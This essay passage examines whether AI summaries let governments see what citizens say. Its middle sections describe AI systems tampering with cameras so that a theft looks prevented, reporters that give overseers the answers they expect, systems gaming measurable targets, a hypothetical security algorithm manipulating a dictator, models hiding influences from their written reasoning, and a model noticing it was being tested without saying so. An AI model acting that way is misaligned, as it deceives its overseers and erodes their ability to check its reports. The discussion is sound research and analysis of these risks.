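The administrator who approves or rejects a finished recommendation is also in much the same position as Weber's minister. Even if AI lets a government read a million pages, the administrator has no more time to check the result. Bullock and colleagues describe interpretability, the study of what a model represents and computes internally, as promising but immature, and they note that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. They warn that automated government could turn into "opaque black boxes" and leave control with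 very few people. They hope that human oversight and better auditing tools will prevent this, but extra reading capacity does not produce either.

### What every picture leaves out

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reply to Bullock and colleagues in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also start from Simon, but they conclude that AI will change what officials overlook and will not stop them from overlooking things. Large societies rely on what they call coarse-grainings, simplified pictures that keep some features of the world and drop the rest. Prices, censuses and opinion polls are coarse-grainings, and so is a language model, which condenses an enormous body of text into its statistical patterns.

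Leaving out detail can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learned to mix poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. The farmers believed they were being robbed, but the system looked technical and they had trouble explaining how it was done. Themes in a consultation summary can hide differences in a similar way. If the ministry files both "too expensive" and "my business would close" under "concerns about cost", the summary doesn't distinguish people who would lose their livelihoods from those who are mildly annoyed.

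Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless accept much of the case that AI could restore rulers' sight. Papers in a Nebraska field office might become valuable when somebody combines them with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington, and language models are good at making such connections. Farrell and Shalizi call the result a "cockeyed synopticon", an incomplete view of everything built from incomplete pictures. They also expect junior officials to learn to make themselves look good in it through the documents they write.

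Their argument rules out a complete view of society, but rulers don't need one. A view that loses information can still show far more than the one before it. Cheap reading also makes some losses reversible. Once Beckmann's assistants had counted the trees, nobody could learn from the nails how much resin the villagers collected. But a ministry that keeps 50,000 responses can have a model reread them next week to answer a different question, for a few hundred pounds. It could even let its opponents do the same. The loss becomes permanent only if the ministry throws the responses away or lets nobody else use them.

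This doesn't answer the point about power, because somebody still chooses the questions and controls the record. It also doesn't help with remarks so unusual that nobody would think to look for them. Farrell and Shalizi argue that any statistical model trained to do well on average will do worse on rare cases, and may give no sign that a case is rare. They quote the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who wrote in 2024 that much of the promise of public participation is that it can tell policymakers about new problems and solutions. He thought AI was good at grouping common views but poor at noticing new ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and a program that checks for missing claims, as ReadingMachine does, should catch some of what a simple summary would drop. But it can restore only claims that the model has already extracted.

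Losses inside the model are harder to correct. Chicago's farmers could at least find out what the grades were, but Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anyone can, in practice, know which features of a text a language model filters out. Some of those features may not correspond to any human concept. Officials who know that a scale reads two kilos heavy can subtract two kilos, but they can't correct for an omission they don't know about.

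## Why might only the models see?

The case for displaced observability starts with reasons why an official might not learn what a model left out of a summary by asking it. The model may represent the information in a form that matches no human concept, or its training may have favoured answers that people were likely to accept. If somebody else runs the model, the official may never get to ask.

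### Information without a name

Suppose a health ministry trains a model to predict which districts will run short of hospital beds. The model uses data on pharmacy sales, bus tickets and complaints, and predicts shortages better than the ministry's epidemiologists. Training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the model relies on the concepts epidemiologists use. Some combination of its internal numbers may rise before every shortage without corresponding to infection, poverty or any other concept people have a word for. The ministry could print out all the numbers and still not know what pattern the model had found.

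The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, took up this problem in 2021. Its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The researchers imagined each model as a network of facts, in which the probability of one fact depends on others. Because both networks reflect the same world, the researchers assumed that some way of translating between them exists, but they did not know how to find it.

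Rulers may not need a full translation. In the LessWrong discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, considers a thief who steals a diamond and hacks the security camera with technology that nobody can understand. She still expects a solution to cover this case, because people can understand that the diamond is gone. Much of what a ruler wants to know is just as easy to understand, such as whether a district has enough beds. But choosing a remedy usually requires knowing the cause. If people have no name for the best predictor of a shortage, the ministry can send beds, but it can't tell whether more nurses or more vaccines would have prevented the shortage.

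Models may also be less alien than this. Researchers who looked at individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, used to find many that responded to unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that reacted to cats' faces and also to car fronts. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, which would make the networks hard to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was largely a misreading caused by design flaws in early networks and weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were.

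Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of internal numbers, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the building blocks of a model are much closer to human concepts than the Alignment Research Center feared. Researchers would still have to work out what thousands of neurons compute together. Similarly, someone who knew every clerk's job in a ministry might not know why it had turned down a particular application.

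### A reporter that gives the expected answer

Cotra's stolen diamond comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the cameras would show after a proposed series of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to its owners. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the diamond still appears to be on its pedestal after a thief has taken it.

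To predict the footage accurately, the predictor may have to keep track of both the theft and the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that it then "knows" (their quotation marks) the diamond is gone. The word need only mean that someone with the right method could work out the theft from the predictor's internal numbers.

The owners need such a method, so they train a second model, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions. People look at a range of simple situations, decide whether the diamond is safe, and reward the reporter for giving the same answer. Christiano and colleagues worry that two very different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and answers with that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize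 results*, which followed a competition for solutions, compares their answers when the footage looks the same but the reality differs. The table below adds the case of an obvious theft.

| What has happened | What the footage shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has taken the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
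| A thief has taken it and left the camera alone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and tampered with the camera | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, which the trainers cannot label correctly because they are watching the same false footage. If they include such a case without realising it, they will label it "yes", which rewards the human simulator and penalises the direct translator. A second camera would let them catch this thief, but a better thief could fool both cameras, and the reporter could learn to predict what people with two cameras would believe. The centre expected the same difficulty if the trainers had more time or help from another AI. It thought they would have to examine how the reporter reaches its answers and penalise the wrong method.

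Even that is hard to specify. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter earns the reward by randomising its behaviour.

A ministry could create the same problem by training a summarising model on ratings from senior officials. The officials would notice a misquotation or a garbled statistic, but they would be unlikely to notice the omission of a complaint they had never heard of. They would give good marks to a summary that matched their existing picture of the country, whether or not it matched the record. After many rounds of training, the model might reproduce that picture. This could happen without the motive a subordinate has for slanting a report, because the ratings shape what the model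 produces.

This argument shows that training could go wrong, not that it usually does. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal as soon as someone could describe a way for it to fail. A ministry's raters can also open the consultation responses and look for what the summary omits, whereas the vault's owners have only the footage. If the raters do this, they reward the model for matching the record. The worry is more serious when people can't make sense of the raw record, as with millions of bank transactions or sensor readings, because raters can then judge only whether the model's conclusion sounds right.

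### When the figures improve and the country doesn't

The vault also illustrates a danger in letting a system act on what it predicts. Fooling the camera may be easier than stopping a thief, so a system that searches for actions that produce good footage may tamper with the camera. Paul Christiano had already applied this idea to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the essay argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. Training works by trial and error, so it needs a result that somebody can score. A fall in reported crime is easier to score than a fall in actual crime, and how satisfied people say they are is easier to score than how well their lives are going.

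Suppose burglars break into 1,000 homes a year and 800 of the victims report it. Better policing prevents 100 burglaries, and reports fall to 720. A new reporting form that takes an hour to complete prevents none, but only half of victims now report, so reports fall to 500. A system trained only to reduce the number of reports will favour the form. The minister's chart of reports would also show a larger fall from the form than from the policing.

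A model that predicted reports accurately might have to represent both the number of burglaries and the victims' willingness to report them. Its internal numbers would then contain information about actual burglaries that the chart no longer showed. Christiano expects people to notice such tricks at first and repair the measures. He thinks that as the systems become more complicated, this work will become too hard for people to do unaided, and they will hand it to systems that also learn from measurable results. Other writers have since called this general kind of slow loss of influence "gradual disempowerment".

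*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, though it does not call any of its three objections decisive. It points out that people and their institutions already find easy measures easier to pursue than hard ones, so Christiano's argument requires AI to widen that gap a great deal. AI could also narrow it, since a government that can easily read what people write about their lives no longer has to rely on counting reports. A household survey would expose the reporting form at once, because the victims still know they were burgled. But the survey would soon become as unreliable as the reports if the government let the same system run the survey and rewarded it for improving the results.

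### The corridor to the ruler

A ruler might see very little through a model that somebody else ran, even if researchers could explain every number in it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote about this kind of dependence in a 1954 dialogue on power and access to the powerful (translated into Russian as *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю*, 2007). He argues, as Weber had, that even the most absolute monarch has to rely on reports and advisers. The cleverest ruler can take in only a tiny part of the truth and lies that arrive each day. Anyone who briefs the ruler, whether a minister or a valet, therefore has a share of the ruler's power.

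Schmitt calls the space around a ruler an antechamber, with a corridor leading to the ruler's ear. As power becomes more concentrated, people fight harder over the corridor, and the ruler becomes more isolated. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, quotes Schmitt's description of rulers lifted into "a sort of stratosphere", where they are in contact only with those who indirectly dominate them. Schmitt thought a constitution could and should prevent many abuses of this position, but that none could remove the antechamber.

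Schmitt's best example is the resignation of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, in March 1890. Bismarck and the young emperor Wilhelm II disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt finds that the core of the resignation letter is a dispute about who could receive information from whom. Bismarck insisted that he was free to talk to anyone, but denied that the emperor had the right to hear a report from any minister unless Bismarck was in the room.

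Schmitt had personal reasons to stress the power of advisers. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and Grimaldi traces the dialogue to his interrogation at Nuremberg after the war. Grimaldi says Schmitt wanted the Americans to see him as an intellectual who had never had access to power. This motive is a good reason to distrust any suggestion that rulers are merely the victims of their advisers. It doesn't affect the Bismarck case, in which an experienced politician gave up his office partly over the right to control what the emperor heard.

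When a ministry uses an AI system, people still control what reaches the minister. An engineer chooses which records go into the system, an official writes its instructions, and a supplier trains the model and may replace it with another version. Any of them can change what the minister reads without falsifying a word, as eunuchs did to the Tang emperors by delaying reports.

A president who asks a model directly and trusts it more than the cabinet still depends on the people who run the model. Schmitt found that earlier rulers who went around their advisers also usually became dependent on someone else. The caliph Harun al-Rashid is said to have visited the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to hear the truth, and Schmitt wonders what he could have learned from such a doubtful source. Frederick the Great came to speak frankly only to his valet, who stayed loyal but became influential.

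The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the argument to AI in his book *Nexus*, using the Roman emperor Tiberius as an example. Sejanus, who commanded the emperor's bodyguard, kept reporting plots against Tiberius, many of them imaginary, until Tiberius distrusted almost everyone else. Sejanus then persuaded him to move to the island of Capri. According to the historian Tacitus, soldiers carried most of the emperor's letters, so Sejanus could control what reached him. Sejanus used this control to destroy his rivals with false accusations of treason.

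Harari then imagines a dictator in 2050 whose security algorithm calls at four in the morning to report that the defence minister has sent assassins, who will arrive within the hour. It asks for permission to kill the minister first. Checking the evidence would take a couple of weeks. A dictator who refuses may be assassinated, but one who agrees lets the algorithm remove anyone by issuing another warning. The dictator could set up a human institution to supervise the algorithm, but that institution might also limit the dictator's power.

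In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, a Spotmedia interview about the book, Harari says democracies are harder to capture in this way. An AI that manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In an autocracy it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

Harari calls his scenario outlandish, and he wrote that no AI system of the time could manipulate a regime on that scale. The same dependence could arise if the company or security chief running the AI pursued power, even if the AI itself did not. His confidence in democracies also assumes that Congress and the courts can correct a president, which they can do only if they learn things the president does not. If all three rely for their information about the country on models that make the same mistakes, they can argue about policy without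 discovering what the models missed.

Tiberius eventually escaped. Someone, perhaps his sister-in-law Antonia, got a letter past Sejanus, and Tiberius secretly won over Macro, who commanded Rome's night watch and fire brigade. Macro then brought Sejanus down. Tiberius needed one message Sejanus had not handled and one force Sejanus did not command. This fits the condition from control theory that an observer can detect a false source only if the other sources provide enough information.

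### Can anyone look inside?

Tiberius could not read Sejanus's thoughts, but officials can inspect a model, most easily by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether that reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, an official would have read a plausible argument that left out the deciding factor. If a ministry's instructions revealed which policy the minister preferred, the written reasoning might omit that influence too.

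Those models are old, and the written reasoning of newer ones may reveal even less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is putting more effort into inspecting activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text.

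The team used to aim for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, but that has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's researchers made a similar change a year earlier, which they explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still try to look inside models. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

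*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of translation. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in ordinary language. The second receives only that description and learns to rebuild the original list of numbers from it. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

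The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in anything it wrote, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even with no access to the model's training data.

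This training avoids one of the traps in the vault. No human rates the descriptions, so a description that merely repeated what people expected would earn no reward unless it also helped to rebuild the activation. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use a word as a private code, so that a reader would understand one thing while the second copy recovered another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which suggests that the words mostly keep their meaning. The findings still had to be confirmed by other methods, because a description of an activation is itself a summary written by a model.

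Other tools don't use written descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its work. The original version averaged measurements from many places in a text, including some that were mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, measures each group separately and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

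Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, returned to studying single neurons. Comparing a model that had been trained further with its original version could help an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had introduced. The neurons were also fairly good at detecting harmful text, though usually not as good as a program trained on labelled examples. The study also tested methods for "unlearning", which train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A model can therefore hold information that does not appear in its answers, as Christiano and colleagues had imagined.

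Such research makes it harder to argue that models must remain opaque, but it does not yet let ministers inspect them. Shone and Dunlap worked with open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. A ministry that rents a closed model over the internet sees only the text it returns, and would have to ask the supplier to examine the activations. The minister would then be reading the supplier's report on a tool's description of a model that had summarised the public's letters. Each of these accounts might be honest, but together they put more steps between the minister and the public.

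### Human officials are opaque too

Rulers have always had to rely on officials whose minds they could not inspect, and people are unreliable guides to their own reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. Models do much the same when they leave the hint that decided their answer out of their reasoning. The useful comparison is therefore between the ways of testing people and the ways of testing models.

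Models are much easier to test than human advisers. A ministry can keep a fixed copy of a model and repeat the same task hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. It could take old consultations, insert a complaint about the minister's favourite project into one version and a similar complaint about something else into another, and compare how often each reaches the summary. Suppose the model drops complaints about the project one time in twenty. The chance that 100 separate tests would all miss this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Tiberius could not have tested Sejanus this way, because Sejanus would have remembered the previous letter and guessed that he was being tested.

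Some models may also detect that they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and behave differently, the way officials do when inspectors visit. The ministry can reduce this problem by building its tests from real work, so that nothing in them looks unusual. Small failure rates are harder to rule out. A model that fails one time in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and it would fail tens of thousands of times if a government used it on millions of records.

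Testing a model on known cases has the same problem as in the vault example, because the human simulator is right whenever people are. But a ministry can test the model against better information than its trainers had. If the trainers judged hardship from written reports, the ministry can send inspectors to 50 districts and see whether the model agrees with the reports or with the inspectors. A model that had only learned what the trainers would believe should fail wherever the reports were misleading. Christiano and colleagues would reply that a sufficiently clever deception could fool the inspectors too. That matters for a system that can tamper with what the inspectors look at, but a model that only summarises reports cannot change conditions in the districts.

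Many human officials can produce a more accurate national estimate than a single model, even if each official is no more accurate than the model. Suppose 100 district officials each misjudge local hardship by about 10 percent, some too high and some too low, for unrelated reasons. If the districts are similar in size, most of the errors cancel, and the national average is off by only about 1 percent. If a single model underestimates hardship by 10 percent in every district, the national figure is also 10 percent too low. The officials' advantage shrinks if they all fear the same ruler, because they will tend to err in the same direction.

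Officials can also defy their superiors by leaking a file, testifying to a parliamentary committee or smuggling out a letter. A ruler can punish officials who lie. Copies of one model do not have separate careers or consciences, so running more of them does not make a leak more likely. A government that replaces many officials with a model can test the model far more thoroughly than it could test them, but it loses people who might have come forward even if nobody had thought to test them.

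Some reports are hard to test, whether a person or a machine makes them. If Harari's dictator has the defence minister killed, nobody will find out whether the assassins would have come, and the algorithm's warning will look like a success. Sejanus benefited from the same problem, because an accused man's death could not show that the plot had been imaginary. The dictator could learn little about the reliability of such a warning from a record of accurate reports on hospital beds or burglaries, because people could check those reports afterwards.

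## How faithfully does AI report what the public says?

A summary of a public consultation is one of the easiest AI reports to check, because the government still has the responses and people can read them. British officials have run several such checks, which makes consultation analysis the best-measured use of AI for telling rulers what the public thinks. The scores vary a good deal with the checking method.

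### Scoring a list of themes

Consult and similar tools work in two stages. The first, theme generation, produces the master list, which officials then edit and approve. In the second, theme mapping, the model marks every theme on the list that a response mentions.

Evaluators usually measure mapping with the F1 score, which compares the tool's ticks with a person's. Suppose someone writes that beauty clinics should train their staff, carry insurance and turn away customers under 18. A reviewer ticks "training", "insurance" and "age limits", but the tool ticks only the first two. The tool's precision, the share of its ticks that the reviewer agrees with, is 1. Its recall, the share of the reviewer's ticks that it also made, is 2/3. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.8 here. The tool's overall score is its average F1 across all responses, and a score of 1 means perfect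 agreement.

If the tool had ticked all three themes and the reviewer only two, the score would also have been 0.8. F1 therefore measures how closely the tool and the reviewer agree, but not which of them is right or whether the tool tends to miss themes or add them. It also doesn't count concerns missing from the list, since neither the tool nor the reviewer can tick them.

### The Scottish trial

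Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. The consultation drew more than 2,000 responses to six open questions, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that four officials helped settle the list of themes, and that six reviewers then divided up the responses, checked the themes Consult had assigned to each one, and corrected them where necessary.

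The reviewers changed nothing for 60 percent of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so in their view Consult missed a theme about twice as often as it assigned one wrongly. They spent a median of 23 seconds checking each response, and longer on long answers.

Makinson and colleagues give most weight to how themes rank, because they think policy depends more on which concerns are common than on exact counts. The reviewers' corrections barely changed the rankings. On four of the six questions, the average theme moved by less than one place, although on two questions a single theme moved by five. On one question, the corrections also changed which theme came first. Consult had counted 318 responses for the leading theme and 277 for the next, while the corrected counts were 250 and 329, so a minister who had asked for the public's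 main concern would have got the wrong answer.

Consult did much worse with responses that didn't fit the list of themes. It ticked "Other", the option for reasons that no theme covered, 47 times, while the reviewers ticked it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's "No reason given" because they thought the person had given a reason that wasn't on the list.

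Some of these corrections were mistakes, because reviewers occasionally ticked "Other" after overlooking a theme that was already there. But when they went back over the rest, they found that most of the missing concerns had been in a longer list that Consult produced first. Either Consult dropped them when it condensed that list, or the officials cut them while editing.

The officials found settling the themes exhausting and concluded that they should have changed the AI's list less, but some of their changes were clearly useful. Consult had proposed one theme for all "protected characteristics", the traits such as race and disability that British equality law covers. The officials gave each characteristic its own theme because they knew what the government had to decide, which nobody could have learned from the responses alone.

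### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

In the Scottish trial, the reviewers saw Consult's ticks before deciding for themselves. People who see a plausible answer first tend to stay close to it, so the reviewers may have accepted themes they would not have chosen. But no tool could score close to 1, because people also disagree with each other. In an earlier test cited by Makinson and colleagues, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes for only 62 percent of responses.

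The public record of the tool, DSIT's *Consult*, reports a test with a clearer standard. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses, and a senior colleague decided the right answers. The advisers matched the senior colleague's themes 70 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Consult, but they took six hours and Consult took three minutes. The advisers also made clerical errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in about 2.5 percent of cases.

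In later evaluations, Consult agreed with human reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other. For the Independent Water Commission, the UK government reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 for the groups against each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), for a consultation on disability benefits, is much larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, concludes that the tool's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

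The design of the benefits test makes this result likely even if the tool is no better than a person. Both reviewers in a pair started from Consult's ticks. If each independently changes the ticks on 20 percent of responses, each agrees with the tool on 80 percent, but they agree with each other on only about 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), plus the few cases where they happen to make the same change. The tool would score higher whether their changes were right or wrong. The same applies to the Water Commission's figures if its reviewers also started from Consult's answers. The two scores in the benefits test also came from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases.

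The Incubator for AI ran a separate check of Consult on responses sent through a campaign website. At first, Consult's F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer, it scored 0.86. Better themes may explain part of this increase, but a score that can almost double between two rounds of the same exercise is a poor guide to how well a tool interprets responses.

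Other results from the benefits consultation are more convincing. Reviewers marked only 4.5 percent of responses as having a theme that wasn't on the list, whereas in Scotland they had added "Other" to 14 percent. Both this rate and Consult's F1 score were almost identical for people with and without a disability. When reviewers corrected the ticks, though, they still added themes about three times as often as they removed them.

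### What changes when reviewers can't see the tool's answer

By April 2026, the Department for Transport had rolled out its own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026). CAT has Google's Gemini models read the responses several times in different orders, and it marks a theme only if most of the models agree. It also looks for "golden insights", which are points that only a few people make but that may matter for policy.

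The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, includes blind and non-blind tests. In the blind tests, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's work. In the non-blind tests, they started from CAT's output and corrected it. CAT found 75 percent of the themes the blind reviewers listed, and 90 percent of those on the final lists in the non-blind tests. Its F1 score for mapping was 0.75 in the blind tests and 0.93 in the non-blind tests.

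Seeing the tool's answer may not explain the whole difference, because the tests mostly used different questions and some of the non-blind ones used newer models. The fairest comparison comes from a consultation on national transport strategy that supplied questions for both blind and non-blind tests. CAT found about 75 percent of the themes on three blind questions and 84 percent on 19 non-blind ones. This gap is smaller, but it still suggests that non-blind tests overstate how well the tool performs.

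The Department for Transport describes CAT's quality as comparable to that of human experts. Much of the evidence comes from eight questions on which most of the human labellers were online crowd-workers. CAT agreed with these workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. Two of the department's own researchers labelled the same responses on only one blind question. Their agreement with each other scored 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, while CAT's agreement with a human scored 0.60. With only 50 responses this is weak evidence, but it suggests that careful specialists could label more consistently than the tool.

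CAT tended to overcount themes, whereas Consult tended to undercount them. In the blind mapping tests, CAT caught 90 percent of the themes that people had ticked, but 29 percent of the themes it chose were ones they hadn't ticked. Researchers who reviewed its work elsewhere complained that it sometimes "read too much between the lines". So officials can't correct for these tools by assuming that they always undercount.

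Officials also cannot rely on the model to flag its own mistakes. The Department for Transport tried using the probabilities that the model gave its answers, but the model was almost certain about every tick the team tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. CAT instead gives officials confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses it has already labelled. These intervals show how much the totals might change if different people had responded, but they don't measure how often CAT misread the responses. In a consultation on driving tests, each question drew about 25,600 responses. If CAT ticked a theme in 20 percent of the responses to a question, the interval would run from about 19.5 to 20.5 percent. But if CAT had missed the theme in one of every ten responses that mentioned it, the true figure would be about 22 percent.

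The department therefore asks officials to read a random sample of responses while they review the list of themes. Its calculator gives a starting sample of 120 out of 5,000 responses if there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5 percent of responses. That should be enough for common themes, but a point that only five people made would be missing from about 89 percent of such samples.

Officials therefore depend on CAT's golden insights for most of the rare points. CAT supplied about 90 percent of the insights on the final lists, but the reviewers had read only a sample, so they could not know what both they and the tool had missed. The blind tests did not score rare themes separately.

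### Agreement about sides, disagreement about reasons

Better models should misread fewer responses than the ones in these tests. In May 2025 Consult was using GPT-4o, which is long out of date. But two models can read a response sensibly and still describe it differently. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, studied this with 1,260 public comments on an American rule about the foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal benefit that helps poor households buy groceries.

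Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium were each given the same task in five different wordings. For each comment, the model had to say whether the writer supported the rule and name the main argument in a word or two. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models identified the writer's side correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time on average. But Mistral Medium divided the full set of comments into an average of 137 themes, Llama into 162, Gemini into 232 and GPT-5.4 into 237. Of all the labels used by either of two models, only about 3 percent were used by both. The overlap was 13 percent when the same model was given two different wordings.

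Najera and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference is only wording, because the overlap measure treats "healthy access" and "healthy food access" as different labels. They therefore grouped labels with similar meanings and checked how often the four models put a comment in the same group. They also repeated the exercise with 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for these comments.

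| How the four models sorted a comment | With their own labels | With the researchers' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They gave two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They gave three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about which side the writer was on | 6.3% | 8.7% |

One comment came from a convenience store worker, who objected to displaying a fixed number of every product and warned that fresh food would spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "Inventory waste", GPT-5.4 chose "small store burden", and Llama and Mistral chose "small business impact". All these labels are reasonable, and all four models could count the worker as an opponent. But an official who reads about worries over waste might relax the rule for fresh food, while one who reads about the burden on small stores might exempt them. If labels differ like this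 across hundreds of comments, the choice of model can influence what the government changes.

A fixed list of categories makes the models look more alike, and Consult's approved list should have a similar effect. Najera and colleagues argue that a fixed list suppresses the disagreement without resolving it. Even with the researchers' categories, the models chose the same theme as a person only 41 to 70 percent of the time.

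The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for tools like Consult, because each model had to choose a single main argument. Consult and CAT can assign several themes to one response, so they could record both the waste and the burden on small stores. The same problem returns when somebody has to choose three themes for a minister's briefing.

Najera and colleagues suggest using the disagreement as an audit. A department would run several models, record which model produced each label, and have people read the comments the models label differently. This would save hardly any reading if the models chose their own labels, since they differed on nearly everything. With the researchers' categories, the models gave at least three different themes or disagreed about the writer's side for 266 comments, about a fifth of the total. People could read those closely, but they would miss any point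 that all four models overlooked in the other comments.

In a small trial of the method, one person labelled 40 comments, looked at the models' labels, and then revised 21 of their own. Nine of the revised labels expressed ideas that were not in any of the first sets of labels. Nobody judged whether the new labels were better, so the trial shows only that a person who reads alongside the models may come up with ideas that are not in the models' labels.

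### Opinions that few people hold

Sometimes only a few people know about a problem officials haven't thought of. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well AI summaries cover unusual opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. To score so many summaries, they trained a small AI model on the judgements of 4,500 other people, each of whom had written an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it.

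To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale participants used.

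The researchers also used software to pick out opinions unlike the others. The summaries represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many who saw themselves as a minority held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, such as one person who wanted more data before judging the tariffs. The software found people with unusual things to say, including one who used AI to help ferment kombucha and another who thought tariffs were restarting conversations about race. A short summary has to leave something out, and a minister probably doesn't need to know about the kombucha. But the method would also leave out a unique warning about a dangerous flaw in the policy.

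The scoring model is the main weakness of the study. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, although this was much better than the 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. If it tends to give hesitant or unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, some of the gap comes from the scoring. The random comparison would not reveal this, because randomly chosen opinions are no more hesitant or unusual than the rest. It is plausible that summaries neglect minority opinions, since Consult had similar trouble with responses that didn't fit its list, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

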